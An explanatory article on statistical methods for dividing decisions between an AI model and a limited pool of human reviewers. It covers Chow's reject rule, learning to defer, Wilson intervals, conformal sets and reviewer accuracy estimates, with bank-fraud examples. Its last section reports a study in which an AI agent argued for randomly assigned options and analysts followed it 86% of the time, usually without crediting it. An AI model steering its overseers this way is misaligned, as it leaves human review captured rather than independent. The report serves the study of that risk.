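# Using confidence intervals to divide decisions between AI and a limited number of human reviewers

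## The problem: many cases, one model and few reviewers

Many organisations use an AI model for decisions that people used to take, such as whether to let a card payment through, whether an eye scan shows disease, or whether a post breaks a platform's rules. The model can decide every case at almost no extra cost. Human reviewers often have information that the model lacks, but they can review only a fraction of the cases, so the organisation has to choose which ones to send to them. Researchers use the word "deferral" for sending a case to a person instead of letting the AI's decision stand. Confidence intervals, which are ranges that show how precisely a quantity has been estimated from data, can help the organisation decide which cases to defer.

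Take a bank whose fraud system flags 1,000 card payments a day. The model can approve or block all of them, and the bank's analysts can look at 200. That number is the review capacity. It means that the automation rate, the share of cases in which the AI's decision stands without review, cannot fall below 80%. (Some of the literature, including the survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, calls this share "coverage", a word that statisticians use for how often an interval contains the true value.)

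The bank can make two kinds of error, with different costs. Suppose that approving a fraudulent payment costs $90 on average and blocking a genuine one costs $10 in lost business and phone calls. For a payment with probability p of being fraudulent, the expected cost in dollars is 90p if the bank approves it and 10(1 − p) if the bank blocks it. These are equal at p = 0.10, the decision boundary. Approving is cheaper below the boundary, and blocking is cheaper above it. A payment at the boundary has an expected cost of $9 whichever way the model decides, and every other payment has a lower expected cost if the model chooses the cheaper action.

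The gain from review is the expected cost of the AI's decision minus the expected cost of the decision after a person reviews it. The model approves a payment with an 8% chance of fraud, at an expected cost of $7.20. If the analysts' decisions on such payments cost $2 on average, the gain is $5.20. The gain is negative if analysts lose more by overturning good decisions than they save by correcting bad ones. The bank wants to use its 200 reviews where the gains are largest, but it never observes a gain directly and has to rely on estimates based on anywhere from a dozen to thousands of past cases.

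### Three things called confidence

A confidence score is a number that the model attaches to its answer, such as 95% for "genuine". This number does not necessarily match how often such answers are right. When it does, the model is calibrated, but neural networks often are not. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. A yes-or-no diagnosis required only the order of the network's outputs. But the raw outputs were poor estimates of the probability of error, so the team had to recalibrate them before comparing the network with doctors.

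A confidence interval applies to a group of cases. Suppose the bank checks 400 payments that the model scored at about 95% and finds 32 errors. The estimated error rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 11%. The scores implied an error rate of 5%, so the model was overconfident on these payments. The interval's 95% means that if the bank repeated the check many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true error rate. There are several methods for calculating such intervals, and their results differ most when errors are few. An interval can also be calculated for an effect, such as how much review lowers the average cost.

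A prediction set lists possible answers for one case, and the method that builds it ensures that such sets contain the true answer with a stated probability. For example, doctors grade diabetic eye disease from 1 to 5, and patients at grade 3 or above need a specialist. A prediction set of grades 1 and 2 is enough to decide against a referral, but a set of grades 2 and 3 leaves the decision open. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) connects conformal prediction, a family of methods for building such sets, with partial rejection, in which a model rules out some answers without choosing one.

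### Uncertainty that data would reduce, and uncertainty that it would not

Checking more payments would narrow the interval around that 8%. It would not make any individual payment easier to call.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the process that generates the data, and it normally shrinks as data accumulate. If a merchant joined the network last week and the model has seen twelve of its payments, the merchant's fraud rate could plausibly be 1% or 15%, and a few thousand more payments would narrow that range. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. For example, a thief and a cardholder may make payments with the same amount, merchant, hour and card history. The model can't tell the two payments apart, however many past records with those fields it has.

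*JUCAL* (2026), which uses similar definitions, adds that measuring an additional feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. A human analyst can do this by phoning the cardholder, for example, but one who looks only at the same fields as the model may do no better than the model. Punzi and colleagues raise the same concern about systems that hand over only the difficult cases, since the expert may find them just as difficult.

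Some researchers dispute the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects to defining epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove, because some ignorance can be removed only with data from outside the system in use. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and would replace both categories with measures derived from the decision at hand and its losses, which are similar to the gain from review. The old terms still help the bank decide whether it needs more records or a reviewer who can phone to find out more.

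### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea that a machine may decline to answer is older than modern AI. C. K. Chow, an IBM researcher in pattern recognition, gave a classic account in 1970, in a paper that Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. A recognition system could identify a pattern or reject it, and a rejected pattern went for a rescan or to manual inspection. Chow's rule takes the probability of each possible class and rejects the pattern when the largest of them falls below 1 − t. The value of t comes from three costs:

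t = (cost of a reject − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer)

If an error costs 10, a manual inspection 2 and a correct answer nothing, then t is 0.2, and the machine rejects a case whenever its best answer has a probability below 0.8 of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that it then makes no difference whether the probability exceeds 0.88 or 0.96, because the machine gives its answer whenever the probability is above 0.8. An interval entirely above or below 0.8 is therefore as useful for this decision as an exact value.

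The rule handles ambiguous cases, where two answers are about equally likely. It works less well on unfamiliar cases, where the model has seen few similar examples but may still assign a high score. The formula accounts for the cost of human inspection, but not for how often the inspector is right or how many inspectors there are.

Raghu and colleagues argued that automating a task includes deciding which instances to automate. They wrote this as a minimisation problem in which the algorithm takes some cases and a budget of B units of human effort is spread over the rest, so as to make the total error as small as possible. On the retinal photographs, doctors alone erred about 5.5% of the time and the network alone about 4%. Dividing the cases between them reduced the error to about 3.5%. Doctors were less likely than the network to err on roughly 5% of the images, and automating the easy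 images also freed several doctors to look at each hard one.

The 3.5% figure comes from the best automation rate the team found, so it is probably slightly optimistic, though a second dataset gave the same pattern. The team could also pick out a group, 44% of the images, on which the network made no errors. The true error rate for such a group could still be slightly above zero because the test set is finite, and a confidence interval is the natural way to express how large that rate could be.

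Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the name "learning to defer" for training a system to take the human's performance into account. They proved that the reject option is the special case in which the human decision-maker has the same loss on every example, whereas real experts' losses vary. In their example, a model is bad at detecting non-pigmented melanoma, a skin cancer without the usual dark colour, so it passes such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the system would do better to keep the model's uncertain answer.

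*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a rule for when all errors are equally serious and deferral carries no penalty. The model should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. If the model has a 70% chance of being right on a case and the reviewer has a 65% chance, the model should decide it. If the model has a 90% chance and the reviewer 97%, the case should go to the reviewer. Chow's rule with an 80% cut-off would make the wrong choice in both cases.

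A deferral policy that assumes a perfect reviewer can make a system less accurate than it would be with no review. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) reports simulations in which the system was 92.7% accurate without review. A policy designed for a perfect reviewer raised accuracy to 93.6% when the reviewer was right 95% of the time, but lowered it to 91.3% when the reviewer was right 90% of the time.

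Researchers disagree about how to train the model in such a system. Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that the classifier can concentrate on the cases it will keep. They show that a simple classifier trained on its own may waste its limited flexibility on cases the expert would handle. Leitão (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, objects that a jointly trained classifier is weak on the cases meant for people, so the system breaks down when some of those people are away. For an organisation whose staffing varies from week to week, this objection seems stronger than the argument for joint training.

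### The forms that a capacity limit takes

Leitão also complained that learning to defer left out the limits on human work. The simplest limit is a total per batch. For example, 1,000 payments arrive overnight, and analysts review any 200 of them in the morning. Raghu and colleagues use a budget of this form, but it counts effort rather than cases, so 200 units could cover one review each for 200 cases or two each for 100.

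A limit per reviewer is stricter than a limit on total reviews. If ten analysts can each take 20 payments, the bank still has 200 reviews, but they are not interchangeable, because one analyst may be good with stolen cards and another with fake merchants. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, distinguish individual limits from a spending cap, which could let one cheap and accurate agent take every case. Leitão points out that if the bank gives each payment in turn to the best analyst still available, the best analyst reaches the limit on whichever payments came first and has no time left for the hardest cases.

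When cases arrive through the day and customers are waiting, limited reviewer capacity creates a queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the cost of deferral as depending on the current state of the system. If a bank defers a payment at nine o'clock, when nobody is waiting, the customer is delayed by a few minutes. If it defers the same payment at noon, behind sixty others, the customer waits for hours and later cases are delayed too. The marginal cost of review is the cost of one more review, including the benefit lost on other cases. Feedback is also delayed, because the system receives the reviewer's decision only after the review is finished.

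The number of reviews may be too crude a measure of reviewer capacity. If analysts make more mistakes as they tire, a review late in the day is worth less than an early one. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human performance as changing with the work a person has already done.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

To estimate any of these quantities, the bank needs records of who was right, but its records are incomplete. If it approves a fraudulent payment, the cardholder usually complains within weeks, but if it blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was genuine. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the true outcome is known only for some cases because earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone could see. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) attributes this difficulty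 to the evaluation data coming from the same decision system one hopes to improve.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through the usual example, bail. A court can observe whether a released defendant fails to appear for trial. A detained defendant has no chance to miss trial, so the outcome that a risk score is supposed to predict does not exist for that person. The same problem arises in medicine. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns neurological patients whose treatment determines whether anyone observes a recovery. It warns that testing a model only on patients with known outcomes can bias the estimated performance, because those patients are not a random sample.

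Even with data on a million approved payments, the bank could compute a very narrow interval for the rate of missed fraud and still know almost nothing about how often it blocks honest customers. One remedy is to audit cases at random. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) does this, and leaves cases with the analysts wherever the audit evidence does not support automation.

### Why "review everything below 90%" ignores capacity

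The obvious routing rule, which sends a payment to an analyst whenever the model's confidence is below 90%, can select the wrong payments for review even when the scores are perfectly calibrated, because it doesn't account for the cost of errors. A payment with an 8% chance of fraud is approved without review, since the model is 92% sure it is genuine, at an expected cost of $7.20. A payment with a 70% chance of fraud goes to an analyst, although blocking it would have an expected cost of only $3.

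The rule also doesn't account for the limit of 200 reviews a day. If 350 payments fall below 90% on Monday, 150 of them have no reviewer, and the rule doesn't specify which ones to leave unreviewed. If 120 fall below it on Tuesday, 80 reviews go unused, although some of the other 880 payments would have benefited from one.

The bank could tune the cut-off to send 200 cases to review on an average day, but this does not always work. In one of Chow's examples, two classes overlap, and the likelier class has a probability of exactly two thirds for every case in the overlap. The overlap contains three eighths of all cases, so out of 1,000 cases, a cut-off just above two thirds sends 375 to review and one just below it sends none. To send 200, the system has to choose at random among the tied cases.

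Wu and colleagues derive the cut-off from capacity instead. With one model and one human, the best policy gives the human the cases where the human's advantage over the model is greatest, up to the permitted share. The cut-off is the advantage in the last case within that share, so it rises when the reviewer has less time. A fixed penalty for each deferral is not a substitute. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that experts work different schedules and take days off, so the system has to accept new limits when it assigns cases, without retraining.

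## Building intervals for the AI's reliability

To choose its 200 payments well, the bank needs to know how often the model is right on different kinds of payment. It can estimate this from labelled payments, which are past payments whose true outcome it knows. It sorts them into groups by confidence score (0.90 to 0.95, say) or by type (such as payments to new merchants), counts the correct decisions in each group, and computes an interval for each group's accuracy. The labelled payments in each group should be a random sample of that group, and the bank should fix the groups before it looks at the results. Narrower groups contain payments that are more alike, but each has fewer labelled ones.

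### The Wilson interval

If the model was right on a share p̂ of n labelled cases, the 95% Wilson interval for its true accuracy has these two end points, with z = 1.96:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 45 correct decisions out of 50, the interval is (0.938 ± 0.092) / 1.077, or about 79% to 96%. For 900 out of 1,000, it is about 88% to 92%. Both groups have an observed accuracy of 90%, but the bank knows much more about the second. Suppose both groups consist of approved payments, so every error is a fraud costing $90, and analysts' decisions would cost an average of $2 per payment. The best estimate of the gain from review is $7 per payment in either group, but the plausible range is about $2 to $17 in the first and $5.50 to $9 in the second.

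The Wilson interval contains every accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share of correct answers, p̂, with the standard error calculated from that accuracy. The textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), calculates the standard error from p̂ instead, so its width is zero when the model has made no errors. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities.

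| Correct decisions | Textbook interval | Wilson interval | Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 82% to 98% | 79% to 96% | 78% to 97% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 88% to 92% | 88% to 92% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 83% to 100% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared such methods on simulated data, where they knew the true accuracy. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook formula for large samples. With 100 cases, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the labelled cases, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Wilson intervals did well even on small samples. Clopper–Pearson intervals never fall below their stated coverage, but they are usually wider than necessary.

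The n in the formula is the number of cases that the rate refers to, which may be much smaller than the number of labels. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with 2,000 texts, 300 of which contain what a classifier is meant to detect. If it finds 88% of the 300, the Wilson interval for that share is 84% to 91%, and the other 1,700 texts do not narrow it. A bank with 1,000 labelled payments, 40 of them fraudulent, can use only those 40 to estimate the share of fraud its model catches.

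The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but fifty payments made with one stolen card in an afternoon are closer to one case than to fifty. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) repeatedly tested language models, with many trials sharing a prompt and a game. Resampling whole clusters of related trials instead of single trials widened the intervals by a median factor of 4.1. The bank can likewise resample by card or merchant. This may not be enough with only a few clusters, since Bowyer and colleagues found that a standard correction for clustering also gave too little coverage in small samples.

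### Ranges for one predicted probability

The bank may also want to know how far to trust the model's 8% for one payment. The usual approach is to draw a new training set at random from the old one, with replacement, retrain the model, and record its prediction for that payment. After 100 repetitions, the middle 95 predictions give a bootstrap range. An ensemble, a collection of models trained with different data or random starting points, gives a similar range from its members' predictions.

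Such a range shows how much the prediction depends on random variation in training. This matters most near the decision boundary. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) found that disagreements between retrained models' decisions were concentrated near clinical thresholds. With the bank's boundary at 10%, some retrained models would approve a payment with a range of 6% to 14% and others would block it. If the range were 1% to 4%, every model in that range would approve the payment.

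The range leaves out uncertainty about anything the retrained models share, such as the type of model. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) estimated the risk of ovarian cancer for the same 100 patients with thousands of models. When only the training sample varied, the 95% range of a patient's estimated risk was on average 22 percentage points wide with 400 training patients and 4 points wide with 10,000. When the type of model, the way of measuring the predictors and the hospital that supplied the data also varied, the average width with 10,000 training patients rose to 39 points, and one patient's range was 99 points wide. With a 10% risk as the threshold for surgery, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about a patient, even though the models performed well on the patients as a group.

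An ordinary bootstrap range is best read as a lower limit on the uncertainty. A bank can get a more realistic range by including other reasonable models, such as a logistic regression alongside its neural network, and data from other periods.

Spread is also hard to compare between common and rare outcomes. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, point out that the variance of a predicted probability with mean μ can't exceed μ(1 − μ), so it is always small for a rare class. To adjust for this, they divide the variance by 2μ. A payment with a mean fraud probability of 2% and a standard deviation of 2 points then has an adjusted value of 0.01 for fraud, while one with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points has a value of only 0.0025, despite its larger variance. On retinal photographs, deferring the cases with the highest adjusted values for serious disease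 reduced missed serious disease by an average of 34.7% across different levels of deferral, compared with using a standard measure of disagreement. The adjusted value is therefore useful for ranking cases, but it is not an interval. Toure and Stephens also found that how they approximated the range of plausible models mattered at least as much as which measure they used.

### Conformal prediction sets

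Split conformal prediction turns the model's scores into prediction sets with a guaranteed average coverage. Suppose the model assigns each payment a probability of being genuine, a stolen card or a fake merchant, and the bank wants sets that contain the true label at least 80% of the time. It needs labelled payments that played no part in training the model, known as the calibration set. The steps are:

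1. For each calibration payment, compute a score equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. High scores mean bad predictions.
2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
3. Find the score at rank k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the share of misses the bank will accept, here 0.2.
4. For a new payment, include every label whose own score, one minus its probability, is no higher than the score at rank k.

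Suppose nine calibration payments have scores of 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85. Then k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.60, so the set for a new payment includes every label with a probability of at least 0.40. If the model's probabilities for a payment are 0.93 for genuine, 0.05 for stolen card and 0.02 for fake merchant, the set contains only "genuine". With probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, it contains "genuine" and "stolen card". With 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27, the set is empty, which is a good reason to send the payment to an analyst.

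The guarantee holds even for a poor model, although such a model produces large sets. The guarantee requires only that the calibration payments and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The score of the new payment's true label is then equally likely to have any of the ten possible ranks, and the set includes that label at eight of them.

Nine payments are too few for a 95% guarantee, because k would be 10 and there is no tenth score. The standard rule in this case, given in *Decoupled Conformal Optimisation* (2026), is to set the threshold to infinity, so that every set contains every label. A useful threshold at 95% requires at least 19 calibration cases, and many more are desirable. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee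 is an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage with any particular set may be higher or lower. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, actual coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024) warn in *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* that if a bank automates every payment whose set contains a single label, fewer than 90% of those decisions may be right, even when the sets contain the true label for 90% of all payments. Suppose 600 of 1,000 payments have single-label sets, 80 of them wrong, and the other 400 have larger sets, 20 of which miss the true label. Coverage is exactly 90%, but the error rate among automated payments is 13%. The bank should estimate that rate directly, with a Wilson interval for the single-label group.

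### Agreement among repeated answers

A language model that reads a customer's complaint or a patient's notes may not give a probability for each possible answer. One substitute is to ask it the same question several times and count how many of the answers agree. If four of five answers agree, the case has an agreement level of 4. The organisation then has to label cases at each level, count how many the model got right and compute a Wilson interval, just as it would for bands of confidence scores, because a level of 4 does not mean an 80% chance of being right. The five answers to one question count as a single case in this calculation.

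Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, illustrate why the labels have to come from the same kind of case. They had a small language model take medical histories, order tests and make a diagnosis, and ran it five times per patient. In a set of common acute conditions, the diagnosis was right 98.9% of the time in the half of cases where the five runs agreed most, with an interval of 96.9% to 99.6%. On a benchmark covering many medical specialties, the corresponding figure was 63%.

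Agreement between runs also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. When Qiu and colleagues removed the radiologists' conclusions from the records of liver cancer patients, the model repeated some of its wrong diagnoses across all five runs. Errors on the cross-specialty benchmark were often easier to notice. All five runs were wrong in 31 of 225 cases, but in 23 of those they gave five different wrong answers. Members of an ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer, since they may all have learned from data with the same gap.

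Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. Qiu and colleagues found that more than 60% of the probabilities their model reported were either 1.0 or 0.95, which made the cases hard to rank. *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) converts a stated confidence c into a probability with Platt scaling, a standard correction. Platt scaling computes A × log(c/(1 − c)) + B, with A and B fitted to labelled cases, and converts the result back to a probability. If A were 0.5 and B were 0, a stated confidence of 95% would become 81%. The corrected number is still a single estimate. To put an interval around it, the organisation needs labelled cases that it did not use to fit A and B.

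### Average coverage and subgroup coverage

Prediction sets with 90% coverage can be right for 90% of people in every group, or always right for 90% of the population and always wrong for the rest. Angelopoulos and Bates use this extreme example to show that average coverage doesn't guarantee the same coverage in each group. No method can guarantee coverage for every possible individual without further assumptions, so in practice organisations check coverage for the groups they care about.

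Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, did this for forecasts of biomarkers in Alzheimer's disease. Average coverage was at the intended level, but a standard method gave the high-risk group too little coverage in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target. They found two causes, and fixing one tends to cause the other. One is using the same threshold for all patients, which is too low for groups in which large errors are more common. For example, patients with severe symptoms had 83% coverage instead of the intended 90%, and a larger sample would not have helped.

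One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, but some groups then have very few cases. If a group has n calibration cases and the threshold is the largest of their scores, coverage is n/(n + 1), so nine cases can't give more than 90%. With separate calibration and a 95% target, coverage was 58% for patients with two copies of a high-risk gene. Zhong and colleagues raised this to 93% by pooling calibration scores from repeated splits of the data and never letting a group's threshold fall below the shared one, but the resulting bands were 1.6 times as wide as those from the shared threshold.

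*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports that going further and calibrating around each individual case sometimes improved coverage in subgroups of hospital patients, but often produced much larger sets and results that changed from one random split of the data to another. The bank can sensibly calibrate separately for a few groups that it chooses in advance and that each have hundreds of labeled cases. It can check the other groups by counting how often their sets contain the true label and putting a Wilson interval around that share. It should also make the same count by set size, as Angelopoulos and Bates suggest, because sets with one label may be wrong more often than larger ones.

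Even a precise risk estimate for a group is weak evidence about a case that differs from the others in it. A payment to a merchant that opened yesterday might score 0.97 and fall into a group with 1,000 labelled payments and a narrow interval, even if none of those payments went to a new merchant. If the bank grouped payments by merchant age instead, the same payment would have a different estimated risk and a much wider interval. Barreñada and colleagues argue that an individual has no single true risk, because every choice of predictors puts the person in a different group. The bank can count how many labelled payments resemble the new one on the features it considers important, and defer to a reviewer if there are too few. Barreñada and colleagues mention an effective sample of ten patients per prediction as a possible minimum.

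### Causes of invalid intervals, and how to check for them

**Drift.** An interval computed from March payments may not hold for later ones, because fraudsters change their methods and the mix of cases can change even if nothing else does. In the liver cancer study by Qiu and colleagues, about 14% of the original patients had the rarer of two cancers, and the model was right on 98.9% of the half it accepted. In a larger group where 37% had the rarer cancer, its accuracy on accepted cases fell to 88.3%. To check for drift, the bank can label a random sample of recent payments each month. Suppose the old interval was 88% to 92%. If 80 of 100 new decisions are correct, the new interval is 71% to 87%, which is good evidence of a decline. If 85 are correct, the interval is 77% to 91%, and the bank needs more labels to tell whether accuracy has declined.

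The AI can get every labelled case in a small group right by luck. Before paying for labels, the bank can calculate the fewest cases it would need if the AI made no errors. Qiu and colleagues required a one-sided 95% lower bound on accuracy (the Wilson formula with z = 1.645 and only the minus sign) of at least 95%. That takes at least 52 cases without an error. With one error in 60 cases, the bound is 92.9%, so the group fails. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many labels, so merging small groups is often better than labelling more cases in each.

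**Trying many thresholds on the same data.** If the bank computes 20 independent 95% intervals, there is a 64% chance that at least one misses the true value. Thresholds tested on the same payments are not independent, but the one that looks best is still likely to have benefited from luck. Qiu and colleagues found that searching the calibration data for the threshold that accepted the most cases made the system miss its accuracy target on new cases much more often. They instead fixed the share of cases to accept in advance. A bank that wants to search can choose its threshold on one set of labelled payments and compute the interval on another. It can also adjust the interval for the number of thresholds it tries. With two thresholds, splitting the permitted 5% chance of error between them raises the minimum number of error-free cases from 52 to 73.

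**Calibrating only on reviewed cases** is probably the easiest mistake to make, because of selective labels. Suppose the model is right on 75% of the payments it sends to analysts and 97% of the others. After 20 days the bank has 4,000 reviewed payments and a narrow interval of about 74% to 76%, which doesn't apply to the other payments. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* describes the opposite error, in which a run of good results makes a system overestimate the model's accuracy at one confidence level. The system then stops deferring cases at that level, so it receives no more labels that could correct the estimate.

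The bank can audit a small random sample of the unreviewed payments and compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on reviewed payments in the same score band. If the accuracies differ, the bank has to weight the two groups when it combines them. If it audits one in 50 unreviewed payments, each audited payment should count 50 times in the estimate and each reviewed payment once. The bank should compute the interval by resampling the two groups separately, because the Wilson formula assumes that every case has the same weight.

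## Measuring what human review adds

To choose whether the model or an analyst should decide a payment, the bank needs to know how accurate both are on that kind of payment. Suppose the model is right on 350 of 500 labelled payments to new merchants, which gives a Wilson interval of 66% to 74%. If analysts are also right on about 70% of such payments, the bank gains little by sending them to analysts, even if the model does worse on these than on any other kind of payment. Labelling another 5,000 payments would narrow the interval to about 69% to 71%, but the bank still wouldn't know whether analysts do any better.

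It needs an estimate of the difference between analyst and model on the same payments. Let both decide n payments whose true outcome the bank knows. Call b the number on which only the analyst is right, and c the number on which only the model is right. An approximate 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is

[ (b − c) ± 1.96 √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) ] / n

With 200 payments, b = 24 and c = 14, the analysts are 5 percentage points more accurate. The interval runs from −1 to 11 points, so this sample doesn't establish whether review helps on this type of payment. The gain from review also depends on how much each mistake would have cost.

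### Estimating reviewers' errors from few cases

The bank can collect such comparisons by mixing past payments with known outcomes into the analysts' queue, without marking them as tests. Each test uses up a review. If one review in 20 is a test, the bank gets ten tests a day, or 200 in 20 working days. With ten analysts and five types of payment, that is four tests for each analyst on each type. An analyst who gets three of the four right has a Wilson interval of 30% to 95%, which is too wide to be useful.

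Pooling the analysts gives 40 tests per type. If they get 36 right, the interval is 77% to 96%, but it describes the team and may fit no single analyst. A compromise, known as partial pooling, pulls each analyst's result towards the team's:

estimated accuracy = (correct decisions + m × team accuracy) / (tests + m)

The number m is large when analysts differ little and small when they differ a lot. The bank can estimate it from how much more the analysts' results vary than chance would produce. With m = 20 and a team accuracy of 90%, the analyst who got three out of four right has an estimated accuracy of 88%. The estimate for an analyst who got 60 out of 80 right is 78%, because there is much more evidence that this analyst really is worse. A Bayesian version of the same calculation gives the first analyst a 95% range of 72% to 97%. Most of that precision comes from assuming that analysts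 resemble each other, so the range is too narrow for an analyst who is unlike the rest.

Partial pooling also guards against rewarding luck. If ten analysts each have 90% accuracy and take 20 tests, there is a 73% chance that at least one gets a perfect score.

Tests on old payments measure how well analysts read a file, but not what they find out for themselves, because an analyst can't usefully phone a cardholder about a payment that the bank settled in March. To measure that too, the bank has to follow up live reviews, for instance by asking a sample of customers a few days later whether they made the payments that analysts blocked.

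### Reviewers who see the AI's answer

Analysts may decide differently when they can see the model's answer. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, latest version August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured how much this matters in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, without web access. The researchers calibrated its scores before showing them to anyone.

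In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability for each one. The researchers estimated how often people were right at each probability shown and drew a 95% confidence band around the whole curve. The band accounts for clustering by person and by statement. The bank's intervals must also account for clustering when it tests the same analysts repeatedly.

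Where the AI's probability was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. Where it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy the AI. They also made less effort when the AI's probability was high, spending about 40% less time on a statement with a displayed probability of 100% than on one at 50%. The main problem was that they trusted their own findings too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. A further analysis, which needs stronger assumptions about how people combine evidence, suggests that they gave about the right weight to the AI's probability and too much to their own information.

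Under the resulting policy, the AI decides when its probability is below 33% or above 69%, and sends the remaining statements to people together with the probability. Agarwal and colleagues tested this policy and several others on new participants.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| The AI, on every statement | 73.3% |
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
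| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but dividing the work was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than using the AI alone. This worked because people's judgments were only weakly correlated with the AI's, so they often knew something useful where it was unsure. Dividing the work also took 55% less human time than having people judge everything with the AI's help. For the statements sent to people, showing them the probability made almost no difference.

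Telling people the AI's average probability made a large difference on the other statements. Among those with an AI probability below 40%, people working alone were right about 61% of the time, while people who were told the average for those statements, 24%, were right 73% of the time. A bank that tested its analysts without the model's answer, and then let them see it in daily work, could misjudge their accuracy by a similar amount. Even the informed participants did slightly worse than the AI, since calling every one of those statements false would have been right 76% of the time.

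The range from 33% to 69% is specific to this model and this task, in which both kinds of error were equally serious. Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the policy for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best policy now sends people a much smaller, though still substantial, share of the statements, and is only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They ran no new experiment and assumed that people would respond to a given probability as the 2024 participants did. Even so, the result is a good reason for the bank to repeat the comparison between analysts and model whenever it changes its model.

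### Deference, and how to detect it

The fact-checkers listened to the AI too little, but professional analysts did nearly the opposite in a trial that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published in October 2026. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in estimating causes and effects from data to evaluate an advice programme for farms, working with an AI coding agent. The analysts had to make four choices, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts, who didn't know this, took the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

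Many of the analysts probably had no view of their own when the agent spoke. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, says that the agent stated its preference first in 77% of the decisions. Even when an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% of the participants repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

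The coin flip had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation to extend or end the programme. The estimated effect was 17 percentage points, but it was too uncertain to rule out no effect. In an exploratory analysis, however, the agent's assigned preferences correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

Both options were defensible, so the analysts were not necessarily wrong. The agent may even have improved their work. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, puts the share of analyses with serious flaws at 55% without the AI and 6% with it. The trial also had only one task, in a field new to the participants, and its agent was instructed to take sides. Still, its results undermine the idea that a reviewer's agreement is independent evidence. If a bank's analyst reads the model's reasons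 for approving a payment and then approves it, the bank has learned much less than if the analyst had reached that decision alone.

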